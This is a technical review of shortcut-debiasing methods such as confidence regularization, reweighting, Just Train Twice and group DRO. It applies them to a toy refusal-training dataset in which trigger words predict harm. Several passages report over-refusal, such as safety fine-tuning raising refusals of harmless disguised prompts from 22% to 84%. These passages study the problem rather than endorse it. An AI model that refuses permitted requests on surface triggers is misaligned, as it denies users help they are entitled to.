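In the FEVER dataset, a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The model can use phrases such as "did not" in the claim as a shortcut for predicting "refutes". Confidence regularization raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER from 85.8% to 86.4%, while the product of experts lowered it to 83.3%. On the two versions of a test designed so that the shortcut doesn't help, confidence regularization raised accuracy by 2.6 and 1.8 points, and the product of experts raised it by 3.8 and 1.1.

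Confidence regularization helped much less with paraphrases. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognize duplicate questions from Quora and tested it on PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. After ordinary training, BERT correctly classified 96.9% of the duplicates in PAWS and 9.8% of the other pairs. The product of experts changed these figures to 71.0% and 49.9%, and confidence regularization changed them to 91.0% and 19.8%. The average of the two figures is higher for the product of experts (60.5%) than for confidence regularization (55.4%), although the researchers describe the result of confidence regularization as a balance point. Confidence regularization also lost 3.4 points on the duplicates in the ordinary Quora test.

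They attribute this to the strength of the shortcut. Word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of the Quora training pairs, and β is above 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% in MultiNLI. Most of the Quora targets are therefore close to an even split, so the main model learns very little from them. The toy dataset is more extreme, with β above 0.9 for 925 of its 1,000 prompts. If real refusal data are similar, the Quora result is a better guide to what would happen than the HANS result. Adding counterexamples helped. With 2,500 PAWS pairs in the training data, confidence regularization reached 77.05% on the rest of PAWS, compared with 71.63% for ordinary training on the same data.

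Utama and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On MultiNLI, the average gap between the two fell from 9.0 points to 5.4 with confidence regularization and to 7.7 with the product of experts. Ordinary BERT is overconfident, so lowering its confidence brings it closer to its accuracy. But lowering it too far would make calibration worse. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.56 to answers that are nearly always right is badly underconfident.

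### Later tests and variants

Later experiments mostly confirm that ordinary accuracy holds up, but the gain on HANS is often smaller. Utama and colleagues also combined confidence regularization with the briefly trained copy of BERT from their work on unknown biases. This scored 83.9% on MultiNLI, 3.2 points above the product of experts, and 67.7% on HANS, 0.8 points below it. They also tested the MultiNLI models on four other inference datasets. Targeting word overlap alone improved results on two and made them slightly worse on the other two, while using the briefly trained copy improved results on all four by 0.4 to 3.0 points. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), where all methods shared one small shortcut-only model, confidence regularization kept accuracy on MultiNLI at 84.2% but reached only 64.9% on HANS, 2.4 points below the product of experts. On FEVER,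 it lost 1.8 points of ordinary accuracy.

The same paper tested whether a small classifier could detect word overlap from BERT's internal representations. It succeeded 88.8% of the time after ordinary training and 93.3% after confidence regularization, the highest figure among the methods. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) had already found that the more strongly training discourages a model from relying on a shortcut in its predictions, the more the model encodes that shortcut internally. This is unsurprising for confidence regularization, because the main model has to detect the shortcut to know when to lower its confidence. In the toy dataset, for example, the target for a harmful prompt is 0.56 with a trigger and 0.98 without one.

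A model can score better on new data without relying less on the shortcut. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) applied confidence regularization to question answering, one shortcut at a time. On three datasets that differed from the training data, it raised scores by an average of 2.33 points out of 100, while the learned-mixin lowered them by 5.31. But when the researchers targeted the tendency to pick answers close to the question's words, scores rose by 2.8 points and the model's measured dependence on that shortcut also grew. They suspect that the datasets share shortcuts. Training took 20,000 to 30,000 steps, compared with at most 10,000 for ordinary fine-tuning, and they ran each experiment only once.

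Few recent papers test confidence regularization. Wang and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, applied it to a small question-answering model and gained about one point on both ordinary and misleading passages. They did not compare it with plain distillation, which could account for a gain of that size. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, found that adding distillation to other debiasing methods changed results on shifted test data by at most about one point on average. They also found that robustness passes from teacher to student best when the two are similar in size, which supports using a teacher as large as the main model. *UNMASK* (2026) reports HANS results for BERT with seven training methods, including the product of experts but not confidence regularization.

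Two variants show that softer targets are neither sufficient nor necessary to preserve ordinary accuracy. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023) also lowers confidence on shortcut examples, but accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 81.2% as accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.1%. *DBR* keeps the original labels. It hides the likely shortcut words in some copies of the text and penalizes the model when its predictions with and without them differ. It reached 68.6% on HANS with no loss on MultiNLI. Hiding words would be risky in refusal training, because the hidden word may be the one that makes a request harmful.

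### Hesitant refusals

A classifier reports its most probable label, so giving the correct label a probability of 0.56 is as accurate as giving it 0.99. But a chat model usually samples its answers according to their probabilities. If the main model in the toy example chose between refusing and complying this way, and matched its targets, it would comply with a plainly harmful prompt that contains a trigger 44% of the time. A user who asked five times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one compliant answer, compared with 5% if the model refused with a probability of 0.99. The model would also refuse ordinary harmless prompts without a trigger 39% of the time. Its accuracy over the whole dataset would be 61%, compared with 100% if it always chose the more probable option.

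Developers can make the model choose probable options more often by lowering the sampling temperature, the number that divides the log-odds. But a temperature of 0.3 raises a refusal probability of 0.56 only to 0.69. At a temperature of zero the model would always refuse, but developers who release a model's weights cannot control the temperature other people use.

Refusals already vary with sampling. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and sampled 20 answers to each prompt at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts did not always get the same outcome (refusal, partial answer or full answer). For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with mixed outcomes was 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one. Outcomes were slightly steadier for prompts with words such as "bomb"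 or "kill". The correlation is weak (0.18) and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that these trigger words make some correct refusals more reliable. Confidence regularization would reduce confidence on the prompts that contain them.

### A floor on the target

A developer could set a minimum for the target on harmful prompts. Mikula and colleagues did something similar. Their shortcut-only models became almost certain on many examples, and the main model then failed to learn those examples, so they scaled the bias weights down. In the toy dataset, limiting β to 0.5 would keep the target for harmful prompts at 0.91 or higher.

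The difficulty is that the soft target also makes the main model less likely to learn the trigger. The table shows the effect of different floors. Its last column gives the probability of harm that a main model would learn to predict from a trigger alone.

| Target for harmful prompts with a trigger | Sampled answers that comply | Harm predicted from a trigger alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (no floor) | 44% | 53% |
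| 0.80 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 90% |

With a floor of 0.95, the trigger has almost as much effect as in ordinary training, where the corresponding figure is 94.7%. A floor therefore makes refusals firm again mainly by restoring the model's reliance on the shortcut.

A range of acceptable targets might work better than a fixed one. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes label relaxation, an existing method that replaces the single target with a set of permitted ones and penalizes only predictions outside the set. If every refusal probability from 0.56 upward were acceptable, the main model could refuse a bomb request with a probability of 0.99 without penalty, whereas a fixed target of 0.56 would penalize that confidence. But training on those prompts would not push the probability above 0.56. Any higher probability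 would have to come from what the model learned about harmful intent from the 50 harmful prompts without a trigger, whose targets stay near 0.98.

The developer could also keep the floor of 0.95 and give more weight to the 25 harmless prompts that contain a trigger. If each of them counted 18 times, they would balance the 450 harmful ones, and the probability of harm predicted from a trigger alone would fall from 90% to 48%.

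## What does giving more weight to hard examples do?

Counting some prompts 18 times is a simple case of reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Reweighting is easier to set up than an ensemble or soft targets because the main model trains on the original labels with the usual loss, but choosing the weights is hard.

### Weights from a shortcut-only model

Clark and colleagues compared their ensembles with a simple reweighting scheme. The scheme weights each example by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the shortcut-only model's probability for the correct label. The weights in the toy dataset are as follows.

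| Group | Prompts | Weight per prompt | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, trigger | 450 | 0.053 | 23.7 |
| Harmless, trigger | 25 | 0.947 | 23.7 |
| Harmful, no trigger | 50 | 0.905 | 45.2 |
| Harmless, no trigger | 475 | 0.095 | 45.2 |

Among prompts with a trigger, harmful and harmless ones now have equal total weight, and the same is true among prompts without one. The trigger therefore no longer predicts the label, and the main model gains nothing by learning it. The user's request still predicts the label.

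Each prompt's weight equals its push at the start of product-of-experts training. With two labels, the two methods also have the same ideal main model, whose log-odds are the log-odds that the data support minus the shortcut's log-odds. Reweighting therefore overcompensates in the same way as product-of-experts training when a shortcut is only sometimes reliable, as with the video game prompts.

With three labels, reweighting and the product of experts differ. Clark and colleagues showed this with a synthetic version of MultiNLI called "Excluder", in which a token at the start of the hypothesis matches the correct label only 3% of the time. The token almost rules out one label and leaves the other two equally likely, at about 48.5% each. Reweighting gives most examples a weight of about 0.5 and the rare examples where the token matches the correct label a weight of 0.97. Those rare examples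 still have only 5.5% of the total weight, so the token is almost as informative as before. When the tokens were random at test time, reweighting reached 70.36% accuracy, compared with 68.06% for ordinary training and 77.33% for the product of experts.

A weight of 1/*b* would have balanced the three labels, but each exception would then count 16 times as much as an ordinary example. Clark and colleagues conclude more generally that reweighting needs at least a few examples in which the shortcut doesn't help. If the toy dataset had no harmless prompts with a trigger, no set of weights could balance the 450 harmful ones.

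On real data, reweighting did better. With it, BERT scored 69.19% on HANS, slightly higher than with the product of experts, and kept slightly more accuracy on MultiNLI (83.54% against 82.97%). Clark and colleagues suspect that the ensembles add to the variation between runs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found the opposite order on HANS, where reweighting scored 69.2% and the product 71.0%, but reweighting again kept more accuracy on MultiNLI. In the reading test with misleading sentences, reweighting scored 41.55, slightly below ordinary training. As in the Excluder test, the likely reason is that the shortcut-only model spread its probability over many possible answers, so the weights were nearly equal.

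Example weights that counter different shortcuts do not combine well. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues multiplied the weights from their three shortcut-only models, accuracy on HANS fell to 54.6%, from 63.8% after ordinary training. The weights against sentence length may account for most of the drop, since using them alone lowered accuracy to 56.9%.

### Just Train Twice

A developer can also find the hard examples without building a shortcut-only model. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method with two stages:

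1. The developer trains a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data, then lists the training examples that it gets wrong. This list is the error set.
2. The developer trains a second model on the same data, but repeats each example in the error set a fixed number of times.

The first stage must be limited because a model that trains too long memorizes the exceptions, which leaves the error set empty.

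They tested the method on four datasets. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell water birds from land birds, and the shortcut is the background. In CelebA, it has to recognize blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The shortcut in MultiNLI is negation, and in CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, it is the mention of a demographic group. The table gives average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It includes Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, as a reference because that method uses a group label for every training example.

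| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

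On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. On MultiNLI, it closed less than half of the gap and lost 3.8 points of average accuracy, perhaps because nearly all the examples it repeated came from outside the worst group. That group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set. In Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training data and 19.1% of the error set.

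The toy dataset shows another weakness. A first model that has learned only the trigger gets the 75 exceptions wrong. Repeating each of them 18 times balances the prompts with a trigger, but the 50 harmful prompts without one now count as 900, against 475 harmless ones. The second model would learn to predict a 65% probability of harm from the lack of a trigger alone, so it would tend to refuse ordinary requests. Repeating them about 13 times instead makes the trigger uninformative, but raises the baseline probability of harm to 58% for every prompt. Weights of 1 − *b* avoid this problem because they give the two kinds of exception different weights.

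### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains both models at the same time. The method relies on networks learning an easy shortcut before they learn the task. In one experiment, a network had to name handwritten digits in images coloured so that the colour nearly always matched the digit. The network relied on colour. Its loss on images that followed the pattern quickly fell to almost zero, while its loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later. This happened only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the task. When a network had to name the colour instead, it did not rely on the digit.

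The first model uses a loss that strengthens this early preference, called generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

Here *p* is the model's probability for the correct label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p*^*q*, so examples that the model already gets right count for more. With *q* = 1, an example with *p* = 0.947 counts 18 times as much as one with *p* = 0.053.

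The second model trains with ordinary cross-entropy and a weight for each example:

*L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the cross-entropy losses of the first and second model on that example. If the first model has learned the trigger in the toy dataset and the second is untrained, harmful prompts with a trigger each get a weight of 0.07 and harmless prompts with a trigger each get 0.81. This reduces the ratio of total harmful to harmless weight among these prompts from 18:1 to 1.6:1.

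When 99% of the coloured digits followed the pattern, the method raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 50.3% to 74.0%. When the first model was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was only 49.9%. Nam and colleagues explain that such a model also learns part of the real task, so it is worse at identifying the digits that break the pattern.

In the comparison by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, Learning from Failure had lower worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice on all four datasets. On CivilComments it reached 58.8%, barely above ordinary training. The researchers think training is unstable because the method updates two models in turn. On Waterbirds, they also tried recomputing Just Train Twice's error set from the second model's mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% when they did so every 10.

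### Why tuning still needs group labels

Neither method uses group labels in training, but the developer needs some group labels to choose the settings. For Just Train Twice, these settings include the length of the first stage and the number of repetitions. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse outside that range.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues normally chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set separate from the training and test data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The worst-group accuracy of Learning from Failure fell further, to 44.1% and 24.4%.

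Average accuracy is a poor guide because the validation set usually contains the same shortcut as the training data. In the toy dataset, the rule "refuse if there is a trigger" would have a higher average accuracy than a model that is right on 90% of every group. The labelled set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, but with half as many, it fell to 76.0%. Labelling a few hundred prompts by harm and trigger would be cheap for most developers.

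### Wrong labels also get more weight

A mislabelled example looks like an exception to the shortcut. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 labels in the toy dataset are wrong. Five of the 25 "harmless" prompts with a trigger are plain requests for help with violence, and five of the 50 "harmful" prompts without a trigger are ordinary questions. These ten prompts get 1% of the total weight in ordinary training, 6.7% with weights of 1 − *b*, and 7.9% in Just Train Twice with a factor of 18.

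The effect on a capable model is larger than these percentages suggest. Suppose the model recognizes intent perfectly and learns how often each kind of prompt has each label. Its training data includes 455 plainly harmful prompts with a trigger, of which 450 are labeled correctly and five incorrectly. In ordinary training, it learns to refuse these prompts with a probability of 98.9%. With weights of 1 − *b*, the correctly labeled prompts have a total weight of 23.7 and the mislabeled ones 4.7, so the probability falls to 83%. The weighting also raises the share of ordinary harmless prompts without a trigger that the model learns to refuse from 1% to 9%.

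Learning from Failure has the same problem by design. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) notes that generalized cross-entropy was originally a remedy for wrong labels, since a model trained with it fits the clean examples first and learns the mislabelled ones slowly. Nam and colleagues use the same loss to find examples that should get more weight, so mislabelled examples will get more weight too. A developer can limit the damage by checking the error set by hand before the second stage. In the toy dataset, this means reading 75 prompts instead of 1,000.

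### Why weights can fade

Weights matter most when a model can't reduce one error without increasing another. A model that uses only the trigger cannot fit both the 450 harmful prompts and the 25 harmless ones. It predicts a 94.7% probability of harm if all prompts are weighted equally, and 50% if the harmless ones are weighted 18 times as much. But a large model can memorize the 25 harmless prompts. Once its loss on every example is close to zero, multiplying some of those losses by 18 changes very little.

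Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weighting strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the share of test images that a network classified as dogs no longer showed any clear relation to the weighting. This was true even when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the networks could memorize those too.

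The explanation comes from simpler models. If a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent gradually turns a linear classifier toward the line with the widest margin on both sides. That line depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect in deep networks.

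Stopping training early preserves the influence of the weights. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a penalty on large parameters also preserved some of it, and removing examples from one class changed the predictions even after long training. When they trained BERT to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while BERT is usually fine-tuned for three or four. Fading influence is therefore probably a smaller problem for language models, which are often fine-tuned for only a few passes. But the length of training becomes one more setting to tune with group labels. In the experiments on Just Train Twice, choosing settings by average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty, which make the weights' influence fade.

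### Reweighting in language model fine-tuning

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls reweighting one of the most prominent ways to make better use of training data, but warns that badly chosen weights can make training unstable or overemphasize narrow signals. *DataFlex* (2026) mentions several recent schemes that, like the ones for classifiers, favour hard examples, including one that gives larger weights to examples with a higher loss.

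*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Clark's formula. It weights each training problem by one minus the model's current success rate, estimated from two sampled answers, so a problem counts less as the model masters it. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, from 76.4% to 79.0% on a mathematics test and from 27.3% to 32.3% on a set of hard science questions. The smallest model did not improve on the mathematics test.

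This scheme targets whatever the model gets wrong, whether or not a shortcut is the cause. It also needs a reliable automatic check of each answer. Such checks are easy in mathematics, but for refusals the developer would need another model to judge whether refusing was right, and that judge may respond to the same triggers as the model being trained.

Other researchers favour easy examples instead. *PriFT* (2026) describes several methods that give more weight to tokens the model already considers likely. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to easy examples to preserve a model's existing skills. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics cut the score of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on a programming test from 28.4% to 16.8%. With their method, the programming score was 26.8%, and the mathematics score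 was 0.8 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that favouring hard examples would encourage forgetting.

For refusals, the two aims conflict. Sanyal and colleagues compute the weights from the starting model's losses, so their scheme would preserve a shortcut that the model already had. If the starting model relied on the trigger, the 25 harmless prompts with a trigger in the toy dataset would get almost no weight.

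*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety training. They selected hard examples, which amounts to giving each example a weight of 0 or 1. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct harmful prompts disguised with role-play or hypothetical stories, sampled 64 answers to each, and kept the 2,388 prompts that sometimes got a harmful answer. They then fine-tuned the model on safe answers to the half that got harmful answers most often. The success rate of such attacks fell from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusals of harmless prompts with similar disguises rose from 22% to 84%. Training on a random half had nearly the same effect, so most of this rise came from training only on harmful prompts.

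The choice of examples mattered more when Gupta and colleagues added an equal number of disguised harmless prompts. With the hardest half of the harmful prompts, 5.1% of attacks succeeded and the model refused 49% of the harmless lookalikes. With a random half, the figures were 7.9% and 30%. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Selecting hard examples only among the harmful prompts therefore made the model more cautious but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. They did not try selecting the harmless prompts that the model refused most often, which correspond to the 25 harmless prompts with a trigger in the toy dataset.

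## What does group robust optimization guarantee, and when does it fail?

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) concentrates training on whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss. This guards against the model improving on harmful prompts while getting worse on harmless ones. The developer has to label every training example with its group but no longer has to choose the weights.

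### The objective

A group of 25 prompts counts for very little in the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the largest group loss instead:

max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₘ)

Here *L*₁ to *L*ₘ are the model's expected losses on the *m* groups. If the groups occur in new proportions *q*₁ to *q*ₘ after training, the expected loss is *q*₁*L*₁ + … + *q*ₘ*L*ₘ. This is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst-group loss, whatever the proportions are. The developer therefore does not need to know which mixture of groups users will produce for this limit to hold.

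The guarantee holds only if the examples within each group stay similar to those in training, so it does not cover a new kind of harmless prompt with a trigger. It also depends on the expected loss on new examples, while training can only lower the loss on the training examples.

In the toy dataset, a model that has learned only the trigger has a worst-group loss of 2.94, on harmless prompts with a trigger. Under group DRO, a model that uses only the trigger does best by giving every prompt a 50% chance of refusal, which makes the loss 0.693 in all four groups. As with a product of experts, learning the trigger alone no longer lowers the training loss, so the model has to learn something else about the prompts to get below 0.693.

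### One step of the algorithm

The simplest way to minimize a maximum is to train only on the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable. Theirs keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually:

1. Measure the current loss of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one.
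4. Update the model with a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose the model is partly trained, the four toy groups start with equal weights, and η is 0.5.

| Group | Prompts | Loss | Old weight | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, trigger | 450 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Harmful, no trigger | 50 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.25 |
| Harmless, trigger | 25 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.43 |
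| Harmless, no trigger | 475 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.16 |

The average loss over the 1,000 prompts is only 0.19, so this model does well on the measure that ordinary training minimizes. In group DRO's next gradient step, each harmless prompt with a trigger counts about 47 times as much as a harmful one. If the losses never changed, the total weight on harmless prompts with a trigger would reach 61% after two steps and 99.6% after ten. Normally the loss on these prompts falls as the model trains on them, and the weight then moves to another group.

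The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* steps, but the proof requires a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the best solution where training can get stuck. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

If the loss is convex, reweighting with some fixed set of weights produces the same model as group DRO, although the developer would have to solve the group DRO problem to find those weights. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights gives a worst loss of 1.0.

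### Why a model that fits all its data gains nothing

For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues used six groups, one for each combination of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word in the hypothesis. Of the 206,175 training examples, 1,521 were in the smallest group, entailments with a negation word. The team trained BERT for 20 passes through the data, enough to fit almost all of it, and then for only 3.

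| Training method | Passes | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | Average, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20 | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO | 20 | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary training | 3 | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO | 3 | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

After 20 passes through the training data, ordinary training and group DRO had nearly the same result, for the same reason that example weights fade. A model that has memorized the 1,521 exceptions has an average loss and a worst-group loss close to zero, so it is nearly optimal for either objective, but it does no better on new exceptions. After 3 passes, BERT could not yet fit every example, so it mattered which errors training removed first. Early stopping helped the worst group only when combined with group DRO.

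A strong penalty on large parameters can have the same effect as early stopping. It worked well for image models but not for BERT on MultiNLI. The paper's own results also include an exception to the claim that group DRO has nothing to gain once a model fits the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%, although the models trained with and without it both fitted the training data perfectly. Many different models can fit the same data, and the group weights probably influence which one training reaches.

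Even with a strong penalty, small groups have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a hyperparameter. With *C* = 1, this adds 0.20 for the 25 harmless prompts with a trigger in the toy dataset and 0.05 for the 450 harmful ones. The smaller group then counts as the worse of the two until its training loss is 0.15 lower than the larger group's. In ordinary training, these terms would have no effect because they would only add a constant to the average loss.

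The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Setting *C* too high worsened performance on the larger groups. The adjustment was not tested on MultiNLI.

### Balancing the groups instead

A simpler way to use group labels is to balance the training data. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with two ways of doing this. One samples every group equally often, and the other randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. The researchers tuned all methods, including ordinary training, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

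| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Discarding examples | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

Balancing roughly matched group DRO on the two image datasets and did slightly better on the toxicity dataset CivilComments. Discarding examples also made training about seven times faster and required no early stopping or strong penalty. Without them, group DRO, whose weights can lose their effect, dropped 10.3 points on average.

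Group DRO's measured advantage can also depend on how well the baseline is tuned. In other comparisons on CelebA, ordinary training gets only about 47% on the worst group, so group DRO appears to add 42 points. It adds 7 points over the better-tuned baseline in the table. On MultiNLI, group DRO still has an advantage of about 10 points after the baseline is tuned.

Idrissi and colleagues attribute the MultiNLI result to the weakness of the shortcut. Only 7% of the examples contain a negation, so BERT has to learn other features. Balancing the data by discarding examples removes the correlation completely but leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 examples. Group DRO can correct a mild shortcut without discarding so much data. This explanation is a conjecture, but Sagawa and colleagues had also found that equal sampling failed on MultiNLI, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% compared with 66.4%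 for ordinary training.

The toy dataset resembles the image datasets because almost half of its prompts contain a trigger. Real refusal data may be closer to MultiNLI. In the mix Lu and colleagues used, about 5% of the prompts were harmful, so triggers may have been as rare as negations are in MultiNLI. If so, group DRO could be worth the extra effort.

### Retraining only the last layer

A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the features it needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained image models on Waterbirds and then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for a model with ordinary training, and from 38.4% to 94% for a model that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background. Both models had learned to recognize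 the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

In their remedy, the developer first trains the whole network in the ordinary way. The developer then replaces the last layer, which turns the learned features into a score for each label, and trains only the new layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. This second step is a logistic regression and takes minutes.

The method's worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, three points below group DRO, though its average accuracy was slightly higher (82.1% against 81.4%). The method needs group labels only for the validation data, while group DRO also needs them for all training data, a drawback that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also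 lists. Labeling groups takes less work for refusals than for images, because a program can search the prompts for trigger words.

Retraining only the last layer is not always sufficient. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it could not recover the real feature well when they joined an easy digit to a hard photograph and made the digit predict the label perfectly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared only next to harmless lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on harmless lesions without one fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some neurons responded to both the lesion and the patch, so no choice of weights in the last layer could separate the two.

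Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network lost in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved worst-group accuracy on several datasets by also using features from earlier layers. Last-layer retraining can also be combined with group DRO. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, applied group DRO to the last layer alone, using examples that the rest of the network had not trained on. A single layer has less capacity than the full network to memorize a small group.

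### A comparison from 2025

In *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), Qiao, Wu and colleagues combined last-layer retraining with a separate weight for every example. They trained the network on 90% of the training data, then retrained its last layer on the other 10%, using a small set with group labels to adjust the example weights. An influence function estimates how the loss on this labelled set would change if one training example counted slightly more. The method increases the weights of examples that would help the worst-performing groups, and repeats the process 50 to 100 times.

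The table gives their results for BERT on MultiNLI.

| Method | Data with group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from influence functions | Validation | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Equal sampling of groups | Training and validation | 69.6% | Not given |
| Ordinary training | None | 65.9% | 82.8% |

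The lead over group DRO is smaller than group DRO's variation between runs (1.4 points), and average accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The more useful result is that a method from 2019 is still competitive on this dataset. Qiao and colleagues also found that their best models did not give the groups equal total weight, which is evidence against treating exact balance as the ideal.

### Mislabelled examples

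Label errors are dangerous for group DRO because a group with many of them keeps a high loss. In the earlier example, 5 of the 25 "harmless" prompts with a trigger were plainly harmful requests. A model that recognizes intent learned to refuse such requests with a probability of 98.9% in ordinary training and 83% with reweighting. If this probability is *p*, the harmful group has a loss of −ln *p* and the harmless group has a loss of −0.2 ln(1 − *p*), where the 0.2 reflects the fifth of its prompts that are mislabeled.

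Group DRO keeps moving weight to the harmless group until the two groups' losses are equal, which happens when the model refuses 75.5% of plainly harmful requests that contain a trigger. Five wrong labels in 1,000 would therefore teach the model to comply with about a quarter of these requests.

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) produced this failure in a simulation with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100. They flipped 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. Group DRO put all its weight on that group, and its worst-group loss on clean test data was 0.35. An alternative method, which trains on whichever group most reduces the average loss across all groups, had a worst-group loss of 0.25. Piratla and colleagues also note that group DRO does worse than ordinary training on several real datasets.

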